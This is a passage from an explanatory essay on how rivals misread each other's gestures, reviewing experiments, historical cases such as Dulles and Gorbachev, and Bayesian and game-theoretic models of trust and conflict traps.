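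As predicted, respondents in more corrupt societies placed less trust in people who smiled. In some cultures, respondents also judged a person less intelligent when smiling than when not. A traveller who smiles to reassure people may therefore have the opposite effect in some places.

People who distrust a smile may not be misreading it. If many dishonest people in a country smile to deceive, people there are right to distrust smiles. They would be wrong to extend that distrust to a visitor from a country where smiling is routine, but the study with photographs did not test whether they do. Corruption also tends to go with poverty and weak courts, so comparing countries cannot by itself show that corruption makes people suspicious.

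### Groups that invented their own codes

Real cultures differ in wealth, language and history as well as in norms, so it is hard to know why dealings between them fail. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), the economists Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer avoided this problem by creating small cultures in a laboratory. Participants worked in pairs called firms. One member saw a series of office photographs and had to get the other to pick out the same ones, in the same order, as fast as possible.

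The photographs had many features in common, so early descriptions were long. With practice, each pair developed a shorthand of a word or two and became much faster. Weber and Camerer then merged the firms, so that a participant had to work with someone who had learned a different shorthand. Performance fell further than the participants had predicted, and they blamed the members of the other firm instead of the clash between the two shorthands.

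Everyone in this experiment wanted the messages to be understood, nobody had a reason to deceive, and the groups had no history of conflict. The private codes were enough to cause the failures, and participants then drew the wrong conclusion about the people involved. But the messages were about photographs, and someone judging a rival's intentions also has to consider that the rival may be lying. The experiment therefore cannot show how much misreading between rivals comes from different codes.

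### What people expect from foreigners before any gesture

In the largest test of misjudgement between countries, culture appears at first to play a smaller role. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2022), in *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe*, had 12,863 people in 51 societies play a contest against foreigners. An attacker and a defender each received ten units of money, worth ten minutes' pay at the average local wage, and chose how many to spend on the contest. If the attacker spent more than the defender, the attacker took whatever the defender had kept. Otherwise, both kept what they had not spent.

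Participants knew only which country their opponent came from. Each made 52 decisions, half as an attacker and half as a defender, without seeing any results in between. On average, they spent 54% of their money, while game theory predicts 30% for players who care only about their own earnings.

Romano and colleagues compared how much each country's citizens spent on attack with how much foreigners spent on defending against them. A defender does best by matching what the attacker spends, but foreigners tended to spend more on defence against citizens of countries that spent less on attack, with a correlation of −0.44. Mismatches were also larger when attacker and defender came from different countries than when they came from the same one.

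Average spending alone would not prove that people misjudged each other. Even when both sides play as game theory prescribes, defenders spend 3.38 units and attackers 2.62, because neither can know in advance what the other will do. But such caution would not explain why defenders spent most against the least aggressive opponents. Romano and colleagues inferred people's expectations from their spending, and this inference is indirect but probably right in this case.

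A standard measure of cultural values, from traditional to secular, predicted neither how much a country's citizens attacked nor how much foreigners defended against them. People from countries with stronger institutions, such as courts and democratic government, attacked less. Foreigners defended more against people from rich countries and from countries that had fought more international disputes since 1816, although neither wealth nor a history of conflict predicted how much people attacked.

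Romano and colleagues did find a link with culture when they compared pairs of countries. They tested whether mismatches were larger between countries that were further apart geographically, genetically or socially, and whether trade and migration made a difference. Only social and psychological distance, an index of differences in norms, values, behaviour and attitudes, was linked to larger mismatches. A country's place on a scale of traditional values may therefore matter less than how different the two sides are from each other. They think these distances partly reflect differences in wealth, institutions and past conflicts, but their data cannot separate these causes.

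Nobody in the contest sent a message or made a gesture, so the experiment measured the expectations people bring to a meeting rather than how they read gestures. If Ann starts with very little trust in Ben because his family has a bad reputation, his gesture may fail to win her over even though they agree exactly on what it means. An observer who knew only that they came from different villages might blame culture instead of his family's reputation.

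### Whether Americans and Chinese explain behaviour differently

To decide what a gesture shows about a sender, a receiver has to decide why the sender made it, which psychologists call attribution. A receiver who attributes a gesture to the sender's character will learn more from it than one who attributes it to circumstances. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph published in August for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) argues that Americans and East Asians make these attributions differently, and that this could lead the United States and China to misjudge each other.

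According to Abbe, American observers tend to explain people's behaviour by their lasting traits, while East Asian observers also consider the situation. In one comparison of news reports on murders, American coverage focused on the killer's personality and attitudes, and Chinese coverage on the circumstances. In another study, participants predicted whether a previously helpful person would help again if it meant missing another commitment. Koreans considered both the person's record and the commitment, while Americans largely ignored the commitment. American participants assume that speakers believe what they say even when the participants know the speakers were paid to say it.

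If people judged rivals in the same way, it would affect how they read both friendly and unfriendly acts. Suppose Ann's trust is 1/3 and Ben moves his shed back from the disputed line, which she would expect from 60% of benign neighbours and 20% of hostile ones. If she attributes the move only to his character, the ratio is 3 and her trust rises to 0.6, so she cooperates. If she instead thinks there is an even chance that the council ordered the move, and that anyone would have obeyed, the ratio falls to 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and her trust rises only to 0.4, so she defects.

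Attention to circumstances might make a receiver slower to take offence as well as slower to accept reassurance. Suppose her trust in Ben is 0.6 and he moves a fence post onto her side, which she would expect from 20% of benign neighbours and 60% of hostile ones. If she judges by character alone, her trust drops to 0.33. If she allows an even chance that a storm damaged the fence and left him no choice, it drops only to 0.53, and she still cooperates.

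Abbe sees a clear advantage for East Asian observers in understanding other people's behaviour. It is much less certain that this advantage applies to judgements about states. In the conference paper *Can a Leopard Change Its Spots?*, Solimena tested the link in a survey experiment with more than 1,700 participants in different countries. Solimena pointed out that a costly signal works as theory predicts only if the receiver explains it in a particular way, and so examined whether responses to such signals depended on people's assumptions about others, such as whether character can change, and on how they saw themselves in relation to others.

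The results partly supported the theory of costly signals. They also showed that biases in how people judge individuals do not necessarily extend to how they judge states. Participants varied in how they explained states' behaviour, and Solimena thinks this variation could affect the risk of escalation. A government hoping to reassure another may therefore need to know who will assess its gesture as well as which country they come from.

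An experiment that Abbe reviews suggests why the bias might change. When people badly wanted a quick, definite answer, Americans relied more on the character of individuals, while Chinese participants relied more on the character of groups. Because a rival state is a group, a Chinese official under pressure might judge the United States by its supposed national character, just as an American official might judge a Chinese leader by personality.

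Another weakness is that some of the direct comparisons with China used students, including the best-known test of how well people take another person's viewpoint. Other evidence comes from the news reports, which were written by working journalists, and from an experiment Abbe reviews, which was done in Hong Kong with refugees from mainland China. Many of the studies come from Japan or Korea, and applying them to China assumes that East Asian countries are alike in this respect. None of these studies examined how American and Chinese officials interpret the same foreign gesture.

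Abbe does cite one blunder by real American decision-makers. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American-led authority assumed that senior members of the ruling Baʿath Party were true believers and purged people who might have joined for other reasons. The case fits the supposed American habit, but without a comparable Chinese decision it cannot show that the habit is especially American.

Some of the basic differences reported between Americans and Chinese have also been hard to reproduce. Cao and colleagues (2024), in *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, retested a range of earlier findings with tasks such as describing pictures from memory and judging an optical illusion. Abbe reports that they found very few differences. Other researchers gave American and Chinese university students tests of reasoning, vision and social judgement, and also found few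 of the expected differences. These results weaken the broad claim that the two peoples think differently, but they don't weaken every finding about how the two explain behaviour.

Student samples could also hide real differences. More educated people tend to be culturally closer to Americans, wherever they live, and tests given online or in English tend to attract such people. This may have made the 51 societies in Romano and colleagues' experiment look more alike than they are, since the participants came from online survey panels. But diplomats and senior officers are usually well educated too, and many have dealt with foreigners for years, so students may resemble them more closely than villagers would.

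Culture can also affect the same person differently from one setting to another. When researchers ask which two of a panda, a monkey and a banana belong together, Americans tend to choose the two animals, while Chinese participants tend to choose the monkey and the banana it eats. The gap shrank when Chinese students took the test in English. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, likewise found that different situations can activate different cultural habits in the same people. A Chinese diplomat might therefore interpret an American gesture differently when negotiating in English than when reading about it in Chinese at home.

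## Reading a gesture from a party one distrusts

Ben offers to hire a surveyor at his own expense and to accept whatever line the surveyor draws. Ann's trust in him is 0.25, so her odds that he is benign are 1 to 3. To judge the offer, she should estimate how likely a benign Ben and a hostile Ben would each be to make it, then apply Bayes' rule.

A benign Ben might make the offer to end the quarrel, or he might keep quiet for fear of looking weak. Ann puts the chance that he would make it at 60%. A hostile Ben might make it because he has found an old deed in his favour, which she puts at 10%, or to keep her quiet while he builds, which she puts at 5%. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, so her odds that he is benign become 4 to 3 and her trust rises to 0.57. Cooperating is then worth 0.36 to her and defecting 0.29, so she cooperates.

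Ann could go wrong by considering only the possibility that Ben is hostile. If she looks for a sinister reason behind the offer, she will almost certainly find one, because nearly any friendly act could serve some hostile purpose. The old deed is a real possibility, but it should worry her only to the extent that it makes a hostile neighbour more likely to make the offer.

She could also count her distrust twice. The odds of 1 to 3 already include her low opinion of Ben. The 60% and the 15% are estimates of what he would do if he were benign and if he were hostile, so her opinion of which he is should not affect them. If she lowers the ratio from 4 to 2 just because the offer comes from Ben, her trust reaches only 0.4 and she defects. The danger of being exploited doesn't belong in the ratio either, since the −0.5 in the payoff table already accounts for it.

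### When a receiver is right to discount a gesture

Ann can read a gesture correctly, become more trusting and still defect. If she starts with probability t that the other party is benign, a gesture needs a likelihood ratio of (1 − t)/t to bring her to even odds. A benign party makes the gesture with probability at most 1, so if a hostile party makes it with probability q, the ratio is at most 1/q. The gesture therefore cannot bring her to even odds if q is greater than t/(1 − t).

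| Trust before the gesture (t) | Ratio needed | Largest share of hostile parties that could make the gesture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 5% |

If Ann's trust is 0.1 and she thinks one hostile neighbour in five would offer a surveyor, she should keep protecting herself after such an offer, even if every benign neighbour would make it too. Her trust should still rise, to 0.36, so a second gesture would need to raise it much less before she could stop protecting herself.

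Hostile states may behave well under pressure, and benign ones may be cautious. Yoder describes both as obstacles to reassurance, and both also give a receiver good reason to assign a gesture a low ratio. Suppose 60% of benign neighbours and 20% of hostile ones would normally make a certain gesture, but the threat of a lawsuit raises the hostile figure to 50%. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.2. If caution also cuts the benign figure to 30%, the ratio falls to 0.6, and the gesture counts as evidence against the sender. Ann should therefore give more credit to a gesture Ben makes when he is under no pressure than to the same gesture made the week after her solicitor writes to him.

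Biased discounting is harder to identify, because almost any single ratio could be reasonable. But a receiver's views about a gesture and about its absence must be consistent. Suppose Ann thinks 40% of hostile neighbours would offer a surveyor as a trick, and only 20% of benign ones would offer one sincerely. Then 60% of hostile neighbours and 80% of benign ones would make no offer, so if Ben says nothing, her odds that he is benign should rise by a third. If she would have held his silence against him too, she is making a mistake, whatever her figures are. She can check for this by deciding, before she knows what Ben will do, which of his possible actions would raise her trust.

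The best-known example of this kind of reasoning is that of John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. When the Soviet government cut its armed forces in the mid-1950s, Dulles put this down to economic weakness rather than a wish for better relations. In the 1960s, the political scientist Ole Holsti studied Dulles's view of the Soviet Union and found that when Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, he tended to think the country had become weaker or was failing, while Dulles's low opinion of the Soviet system stayed the same.

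Dulles's explanation of the cuts was reasonable taken alone. A hostile government that was short of workers would also have cut its army, especially if it was acquiring nuclear weapons and needed fewer soldiers. The cuts would then be about as likely from a hostile government as from a friendly one, giving a likelihood ratio close to 1. The pattern of attributing every friendly act to weakness and every unfriendly one to malice is harder to defend, because it allows trust to fall but never rise. A receiver who knows in advance that the evidence can only lower its trust should already have lowered it. However, Holsti relied largely on Dulles's public statements, and a secretary of state may have political reasons to sound unimpressed.

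### Why unfriendly acts count for more

Kim (2021), in *Quick on the Draw*, asked a representative sample of Americans about another state's troop movements. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of its army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Kim attributes the difference to negativity bias, a tendency to give bad news more weight than good.

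If such a bias distorts the ratios, it can make a mixed record look hostile. Suppose Ben does one friendly thing with a true ratio of 4 and one unfriendly thing with a true ratio of 1/4, which should cancel out. If Ann gives the friendly act a ratio of only 1.5, the pair multiplies her odds by 0.375. Her trust, if it starts at 0.5, falls to 0.27 after one such pair and to 0.12 after a second.

Johnson and Tierney (2019), in *Bad World*, argue that this bias affects international politics widely. They suggest it may have evolved because missing a danger is more likely to be fatal than missing an opportunity. They note that scholars have described many exaggerated threats, such as the nineteenth-century British fear that Russia would invade India, but almost nobody has argued that states generally underestimate threats. Because people also tend to be too optimistic about their own abilities,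 a leader may overestimate both the danger from a rival and the chance of defeating that rival.

Lopsided ratios can sometimes be correct, however. A hostile party often has reason to fake friendliness, while a benign party that wants to reassure has little reason to fake hostility. If 60% of benign parties and 40% of hostile ones would withdraw troops, the ratio for a withdrawal is 1.5. If 10% of benign parties and 40% of hostile ones would mobilise, the ratio for a mobilisation is 1/4. Ann used the same figures above, but here they are correct. A government can also send withdrawn troops back, so a withdrawal may remove less danger than a mobilisation creates. Kim's respondents may have been thinking of reasons like these.

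The better evidence for a true bias comes from the psychology experiments that Johnson and Tierney review. Experimenters could make good and bad stimuli equal in size and frequency, and the bad ones still had more effect. The experiments don't show how large the bias is when officials judge a rival, or how often it changes a decision.

Officials also sometimes underestimate a threat. Fuhrmann (2015), in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, describes a State Department telegram of July 1972 reporting no evidence that India planned a nuclear test. India was already preparing one and carried it out two years later. By contrast, in an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was continuing programmes to build weapons of mass destruction.

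Receivers may be harsher when they decide quickly. *Shooting from the Hip* (Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, forthcoming) reports four studies, including an experiment with time pressure and an analysis of Cold War texts by American officials. In these studies, people relying on intuition favoured retaliation and standing firm, while those who thought carefully favoured diplomacy. Ann may therefore judge Ben's gesture more kindly if she takes the time to consider what a benign Ben would have done, though this research did not test that procedure.

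### When a gesture reassures the wrong people

In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public, in which costly signals of this kind were most likely to change the beliefs of people who needed reassurance least. The signals therefore widened the differences in opinion, even though people who distrusted Iran had more to learn from them.

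Kertzer and colleagues explain this by motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's outlook and dismiss information that doesn't. In their account, a gesture's cost depends partly on who is judging it, so a sender needs to know something about the receiver's outlook. Theories of signalling usually treat cost as a property of the gesture alone.

But opinions can move apart even when everybody reads a gesture in the same unbiased way. Suppose Ann's trust in Ben is 0.05 and her sister's is 0.5. They agree that each gesture he makes has a ratio of 3 and gives them new information.

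| Gestures so far | Ann's trust | Her sister's trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Two | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Three | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Four | 0.81 | 0.99 |

After one gesture, the gap between them grows from 0.45 to 0.61, although neither has made a mistake. After four, it falls to 0.18. If Ann were a motivated sceptic who gave each gesture a ratio of 1.2, four gestures would raise her trust to only 0.10. A series of gestures therefore distinguishes bias from deep but reasonable distrust much better than a single agreement does.

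Officials, who negotiate nuclear deals, might respond differently from members of the public. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) studied members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Both sunk costs and tied hands changed the politicians' judgement of how resolved another state was. How credible they found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than on their military or political experience.

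That experiment concerned willingness to fight rather than friendliness, but it suggests that experience does not remove the influence of outlook. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that scholars tend to exaggerate the difference. Surveys of the public are therefore probably a better guide to officials than they might appear.

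### How American officials read Gorbachev

After becoming the Soviet leader in 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev made a long series of gestures to a distrustful United States. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh, 2007) summarises Kydd's study of how these gestures affected the opinions of American leaders, commentators and newspaper editorials. In 1985, the Soviet government proposed an end to nuclear tests and to the deployment of intermediate-range missiles. These proposals required little sacrifice or risk, and they hardly changed American beliefs about Soviet motives.

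Four later steps by the Soviet Union raised trust among people as different as liberals on the left and Ronald Reagan. It accepted the American "zero option" in the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces, withdrew from Afghanistan, cut its conventional forces without asking for anything in return, and accepted the revolutions against Communist rule in eastern Europe. Walsh argues that hawks and doves, who begin with different beliefs about a rival, should both come to trust it more when they see a consistent series of costly signals.

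The contrast with Dulles is striking because one of these steps was a troop cut much like those he had dismissed as a product of economic weakness. That explanation was still possible, since the Soviet economy was again in trouble. But a hostile government that only wanted to save money would have had less reason to let friendly governments fall on its own border. Each step that economic weakness could not easily explain made weakness a less plausible explanation for the whole series.

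A receiver can also overestimate how much a series of gestures shows. Ann and her sister could multiply the ratios because each gesture gave them new evidence. If Ben is short of money, he might drop a lawsuit, cancel an extension and sell his digger for that reason alone. He would do all three even if he were hostile, so once Ann has allowed for this possibility on seeing the first gesture, the other two are much weaker evidence of goodwill than they seem.

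The American response may have reflected lower danger as well as greater trust. A Soviet Union that had left Afghanistan and was withdrawing from eastern Europe was less able to threaten the West, whatever its intentions. Kydd's evidence covers beliefs about motives as well as policy, so reduced danger is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the same steps changed both danger and trust, so their effects are difficult to separate.

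Walsh mainly wants to explain why American leaders offered little economic help even after they agreed that Soviet behaviour had changed. They went to some trouble to reassure the Soviet government about German unification and to reform NATO, the Western military alliance, but economic help was arguably more important to the Soviet Union and the new governments in eastern Europe. In September 1989, a Senate committee approved $1.2 billion over three years for Poland and Hungary, more than President George Bush wanted to spend. In 1990 and 1991, the United States provided only 7.7% of the aid committed to eastern Europe, while the European Community and its members provided 74.2%. The United States gave the Soviet Union almost no direct aid, and in July 1990 Bush turned down a German and French proposal to consider a Soviet request for $15–20 billion.

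According to Walsh, the dispute over aid was mainly about the budget. Bush's foreign policy advisers wanted to reward the changes, but he sided with the advisers who wanted to hold down spending. Officials disagreed about some facts, such as whether aid would work and whether Gorbachev was serious about economic reform. But for the most part they believed his foreign policy had changed and still didn't want to pay. Walsh draws heavily on the memoirs of Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, who had reason to present the decision as a matter of money rather than judgement. Still, their account fits the larger sums Congress was willing to provide.

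A sender can easily mistake a cold response for disbelief. If Ann believes Ben's offer but cannot afford her half of a new fence, a more generous offer to prove his sincerity will not solve the problem.

### Signals that receivers do not act on

In other cases, a gesture reveals something about the sender, but the receiver still doesn't respond. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this in three experiments on deterrence, where the sender wants to appear determined rather than friendly. He randomly gave some senders more reason to stand firm, and they were more likely to sink costs, so the signal carried information. But receivers did not back down as the senders expected.

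One possible reason is that a sunk cost does not change what the sender will gain or lose next, so a receiver who thinks only about the sender's future choices may ignore it. It would be more useful to ask what kind of sender would have paid it. Gestures that exposed the sender to more exploitation did raise trust more in Yoder and Haynes's game, perhaps because receivers can appreciate that risk more easily than a fee, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

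Fuhrmann looked for the same gap in the history of nuclear programmes. The technology for making nuclear fuel can also make material for bombs, so other governments have to guess what a country wants it for. His conference paper covers countries that had this technology but had not yet openly tested a bomb. For every year from 1945 to 2000, it pairs each of them with its neighbours and the major powers, and records whether the other state started a military dispute, anything from a threat to a war.

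He examined three costly signals. Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most members not to seek nuclear weapons, and investing heavily in nuclear energy should both reassure other governments, while publicly promising to build a bomb should alarm them. He also considered whether the country's leader had once been a rebel, because he expected other governments to see former rebels as aggressive and unreliable.

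| Feature of the nuclear-capable country | Simple comparison of disputes | After allowing for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the treaty | About 40% fewer | No clear link |
| Invested heavily in nuclear energy | Nearly 30% fewer | No clear link |
| Promised to build a bomb | About twice as many | No clear link |
| Led by a former rebel | Three times as many | 67% higher probability |

The other causes included distance, military power, democracy and past disputes. Fuhrmann concludes that governments judge a country's nuclear programme more by who leads the country than by the signals that country sends. Relying on a leader's past may be reasonable, because former rebels are more aggressive on average. But he warns that a government that has labelled a leader a rebel may play down later evidence of peaceful intentions, and so count the same distrust twice.

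The case against costly signals is weaker than it looks. Fuhrmann's estimates are imprecise and could hide a sizeable effect. Those for joining the treaty are compatible with anything from a 45% fall in the odds of a dispute to a 60% rise. Disputes are also an indirect measure of belief. A government may believe a rival wants the bomb and still not threaten it, or may quarrel with it over something unrelated, such as fishing rights. Countries that expect trouble may also be more likely to join a treaty for safety, which would make the treaty look less effective than it is.

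Fuhrmann tried to deal with some of these problems. When he looked only at established rivals, who should care most about each other's nuclear plans, the signals still had no clear effect. The leader's past had no clear effect either, perhaps because rivals already assume the worst. Nor did he find a clear effect of the signals on serious plans to attack nuclear sites, but there were only 40 such cases, counting each pair of countries once per year, and his original rules excluded 21 of them. In his own account, West Germany's ratification of the treaty in 1975 seems to have worked as a signal. Many observers in Moscow and Washington had worried about the country's nuclear intentions until then, and afterward considered the matter settled.

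### Reading a gesture in a group

Governments usually interpret gestures in meetings. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) compared groups with individuals in a large experiment on judging an adversary's resolve. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and revised them less in response to new information. Wayne and colleagues suggest that in small groups, first impressions may shape beliefs more than any later signal, costly or not.

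This experiment also concerned resolve, so it is only indirect evidence about friendly gestures. An earlier paper, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022), reports three large experiments on biases that bear on such gestures more directly. These include reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it, and the tendency to see harm as deliberate. Groups were as biased as individuals. Whether a group had a leader or decided as equals made little difference, and diverse groups were no less biased than similar-minded ones.

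Discussion can also make beliefs less accurate. In *Are more heads more motivated than one?*, Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue (2025) found that groups and individuals began with similar beliefs, but that groups became more pessimistic and less accurate over time. Groups with stronger self-serving motives exchanged more messages and ended further from the first proposals. In Wayne and colleagues' study, by contrast, the groups' beliefs differed at the outset and then hardly moved. The participants in the 2025 study were not judging a rival's gestures, however, so both results may be right for different tasks.

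The mix of advisers seems to affect how a leader responds to a rival. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, examined 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated the debate, the more likely presidents were to choose conflict, even after controlling for the presidents' own views. Some of this may be because presidents call in more hawkish advisers when they face a more dangerous problem. But a government whose meetings consist mainly of hawks should at least ask whether anyone has described what a benign rival would have done.

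### Trying to see things from the other side

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) found that asking people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they preferred, but could often lead them towards escalation rather than cooperation. The survey experiment, with members of the public in the United States and China, tested the usual advice that a suspicious receiver should imagine the other party's point of view. The advice assumes that the receiver will then see that the other party is frightened rather than greedy. Responses also showed signs of the security dilemma, especially in China.

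*Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) explains that the direction of perspective taking's effect depended on what people already believed about the adversary. If Ann thinks Ben is hostile, imagining his point of view may show her more clearly how he would exploit her. In another experiment the paper reviews, by Don Casler and Dylan Groves, perspective taking did increase cooperation, but only among Americans with certain party loyalties.

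Perspective taking can lead to conflict even when Ann does it well. Suppose her trust in Ben is 0.7, so she would cooperate if she expected every benign neighbour to do the same. She then pictures the quarrel from his side, realises how threatening she must look, and concludes that even a benign Ben is as likely to defect out of fear as to cooperate. This lowers her estimate of the chance that he cooperates to 0.35. Cooperating is now worth 0.025 to her and defecting 0.175, so she defects, even though she has learned nothing bad about his motives and may have understood his fear perfectly.

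The same insight could prevent a conflict if she used it to explain something Ben had already done. Suppose her trust is 0.6 and he puts up a security camera facing her garden. She would expect this from 60% of hostile neighbours and 15% of benign ones, so her trust falls to 0.27. If she realises that fear might lead a benign neighbour to do the same, and raises the 15% to 45%, her trust falls only to 0.53 and she can still cooperate. Recognising that fear can cause unfriendly acts makes them weaker evidence of hostility, but it also gives her a reason to expect more of them.

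All of this assumes that people who try to see another's point of view succeed. Landau-Wells tested this assumption in a survey experiment with 839 participants in the United States. She asked some of them why they considered either climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, in terms of nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. She asked others to guess how people concerned about the issue would answer. The participants were not adversaries and had no reason to deceive each other.

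She counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers given by concerned people, then compared the results with 500 sets of random answers. Overall, participants guessed better than chance, but only because of those who themselves thought the issue was dangerous. The other participants were accurate less often than random answers would have been.

These participants' inaccurate guesses were still closer to the right range than random ones, which suggests that they were trying but had the wrong picture of the people they were imagining. Shared politics did not explain the difference, since believing that the issue was dangerous predicted accuracy better than sharing a party or ideology did. Thinking about the concerned people's emotions first, as some scholars of diplomacy recommend, did not help either.

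A receiver in a security dilemma is likely to have the same trouble. Ben is afraid of something that Ann considers harmless, such as her plan to widen her drive, and participants guessed badly when beliefs differed in this way. Landau-Wells studied opinions about public issues rather than threats between rivals, and her participants guessed the views of a large group rather than one person. But rivals also face deception, secrecy and time pressure, so there is little reason to think they would find the task easier.

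The result suggests that Ann might ask for help from someone who agrees with Ben that the wider drive is a threat. That person may explain his behaviour better than she can by imagining his point of view, however hard she tries. A government could likewise consult an analyst who takes the rival's fears seriously, even if most officials think them absurd. The analyst might describe more accurately what a benign but frightened rival would do, although officials would still have to judge how likely they were to be facing one.

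## How one misread gesture becomes lasting conflict

Even a receiver who judges motives well can be wrong about what the sender did. Ben trims the hedge, and Ann retaliates because she thinks he has cut into her side. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's turn-taking game, a quarrel like this can end within a few rounds, go on for ever, or keep stopping and restarting, depending on what each side can find out about the original mistake.

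### One round of the game

As before, Ben moves first, and Ann mistakes his cooperation for defection with probability π. In this example, π is 0.1 and both start with mistrust of 0.3.

Ben will open with cooperation if his mistrust is below 0.63, the limit given in the first section. The general formula for it is

1 − l / ((1 + l)(1 − π)).

Ben's mistrust is only 0.3, so he cooperates. If Ann sees this correctly, she knows he is benign, because hostile players in this model never cooperate. If she sees a defection, either he is hostile (probability 0.3) or he is benign and she has misread him (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07). Her mistrust therefore rises to 0.3 / 0.37, or about 0.81. Cooperating is now worth −0.22 to her and defecting 0.09, so she defects, and Ben gets −0.5 for cooperating.

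When both players move at once, two benign players can fight because each expects the other to fight. Taking turns removes that danger as long as the first player's mistrust is below 0.63. Ben knows that Ann will usually see his cooperation and return it, so he has no reason to defect out of fear. In this game, a conflict between two benign players has to start with a misreading.

More frequent misreadings cause more conflict until signals become so unreliable that people stop acting on them, so moderately unreliable signals do the most harm. If Ann misread more than 43% of friendly moves, an apparent defection would be such weak evidence that she would cooperate anyway, and two benign players would never fight.

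Acemoglu and Wolitzky then repeated the game, with the players taking turns to move first. Each player's type stays the same, and each learns only from the other's opening moves. The players care only about the current round, so neither would make a sacrifice now to improve relations later.

The results below hold only if both players start with the same level of mistrust and that level is below the 0.63 limit. π must also be less than g / (1 + l), which is one third with the table's payoffs. The numbers here meet these conditions. If both players started with mistrust above 0.63, they would defect in every round.

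### When the sender learns of the mistake

Suppose Ann shouts over the fence that Ben has moved the boundary, so he knows how she saw his first move. Her mistrust is 0.81 and it is her turn to open, so she defects. Ben knows that even a benign Ann would defect after what she thinks she saw, so he learns nothing about her type from her defection, and his mistrust stays at 0.3.

Ben therefore opens the third round by cooperating. Nine times in ten Ann sees this correctly, realises that he is benign and cooperates from then on. If she misreads him again, her mistrust rises to 0.98, but Ben knows about that mistake too and tries again in the fifth round. The chance that she misreads both attempts is 1%.

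Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that two benign players in this version eventually reach lasting peace with probability 1, however unlucky they are at the start. Misreadings alone therefore cannot keep a conflict going if both sides know when they happen. The speed of recovery depends heavily on the assumption that a hostile player never cooperates, which lets one correctly seen gesture remove any amount of mistrust. If hostile players sometimes cooperated as a trick, as they can in Kydd's two-round game, Ann would need more evidence.

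### When only the receiver knows what she saw

Usually the sender cannot see the receiver's mistake. A government may not know whether a rival sees its military spending as normal or provocative. After a border skirmish, it may not know whether the rival blames a rash lieutenant or a change of strategy. Early in the First World War, allegations of German atrocities helped to escalate the fighting, but the German side did not fully realise this.

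Suppose that Ann says nothing about the hedge. She again defects when her turn comes, but now Ben has to guess why. She may be hostile, which had a probability of 0.3. If she is benign, she may have misread his move in the first round, or she may have seen it correctly and cooperated in the second round, only for him to misread her. The chance of at least one misreading in two moves is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so his mistrust becomes

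0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.19) = 0.69.

This is above 0.63, so he opens the third round by defecting. Ann learns nothing from that, because she would expect Ben to answer her defection with his own whether he was benign or hostile. Her mistrust stays at 0.81 and she defects again in the fourth round, by which time they are in a conflict trap.

| Round | If Ben knows that Ann misread him | If he does not know |
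|---|---|---|
| 1: Ben cooperates, Ann sees defection | Ann's mistrust rises to 0.81 | Ann's mistrust rises to 0.81 |
| 2: Ann defects | Ben's mistrust stays at 0.30 | Ben's mistrust rises to 0.69 |
| 3: Ben opens | He cooperates, and Ann's mistrust will probably fall to 0 | He defects, and Ann's mistrust stays at 0.81 |
| 4: Ann opens | She cooperates if she saw his last move correctly | She defects, and Ben's mistrust stays at 0.69 |

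Ann's misperception is the same in both columns. The trap arises only if Ben also misunderstands how she saw his first move. Both players reason correctly at every step, but further rounds do not help them because benign and hostile players would now behave the same way. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this with a "war trap" in a 2013 model by Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, in which players can also mistake hostile acts for friendly ones.

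With these numbers, only a misreading in the first round leads to permanent conflict, which happens to one benign pair in ten. If Ann sees the first move correctly, she knows for certain that Ben is benign. If he then misreads her friendly move in the second round and defects in the third, she can work out that he made a mistake, so she keeps cooperating until he reads her move correctly.

The trap also depends on Ben's mistrust rising above 0.63 when he sees Ann defect. If both had started with mistrust of 0.2 instead of 0.3, his would have reached only 0.57, and he would have started the third round by cooperating. At a misreading rate (π) of 0.1, one early mistake is certain to cause permanent conflict only if initial mistrust is above about 0.24. With initial mistrust of 0.3, the same outcome is certain only if π is below about 0.15, because if Ben knew that misreadings were common, he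 would be readier to blame Ann's defection on one.

The assumption that players ignore the future also matters. If Ben cooperated in the third round despite mistrust of 0.69, he would lose about 0.09 on average in that round. But there is a 28% chance that Ann is benign and would see his move correctly, and peace would then be worth nearly 1 to him in each later round. If he gave the next round even half the weight of the current one, cooperating would be worthwhile.

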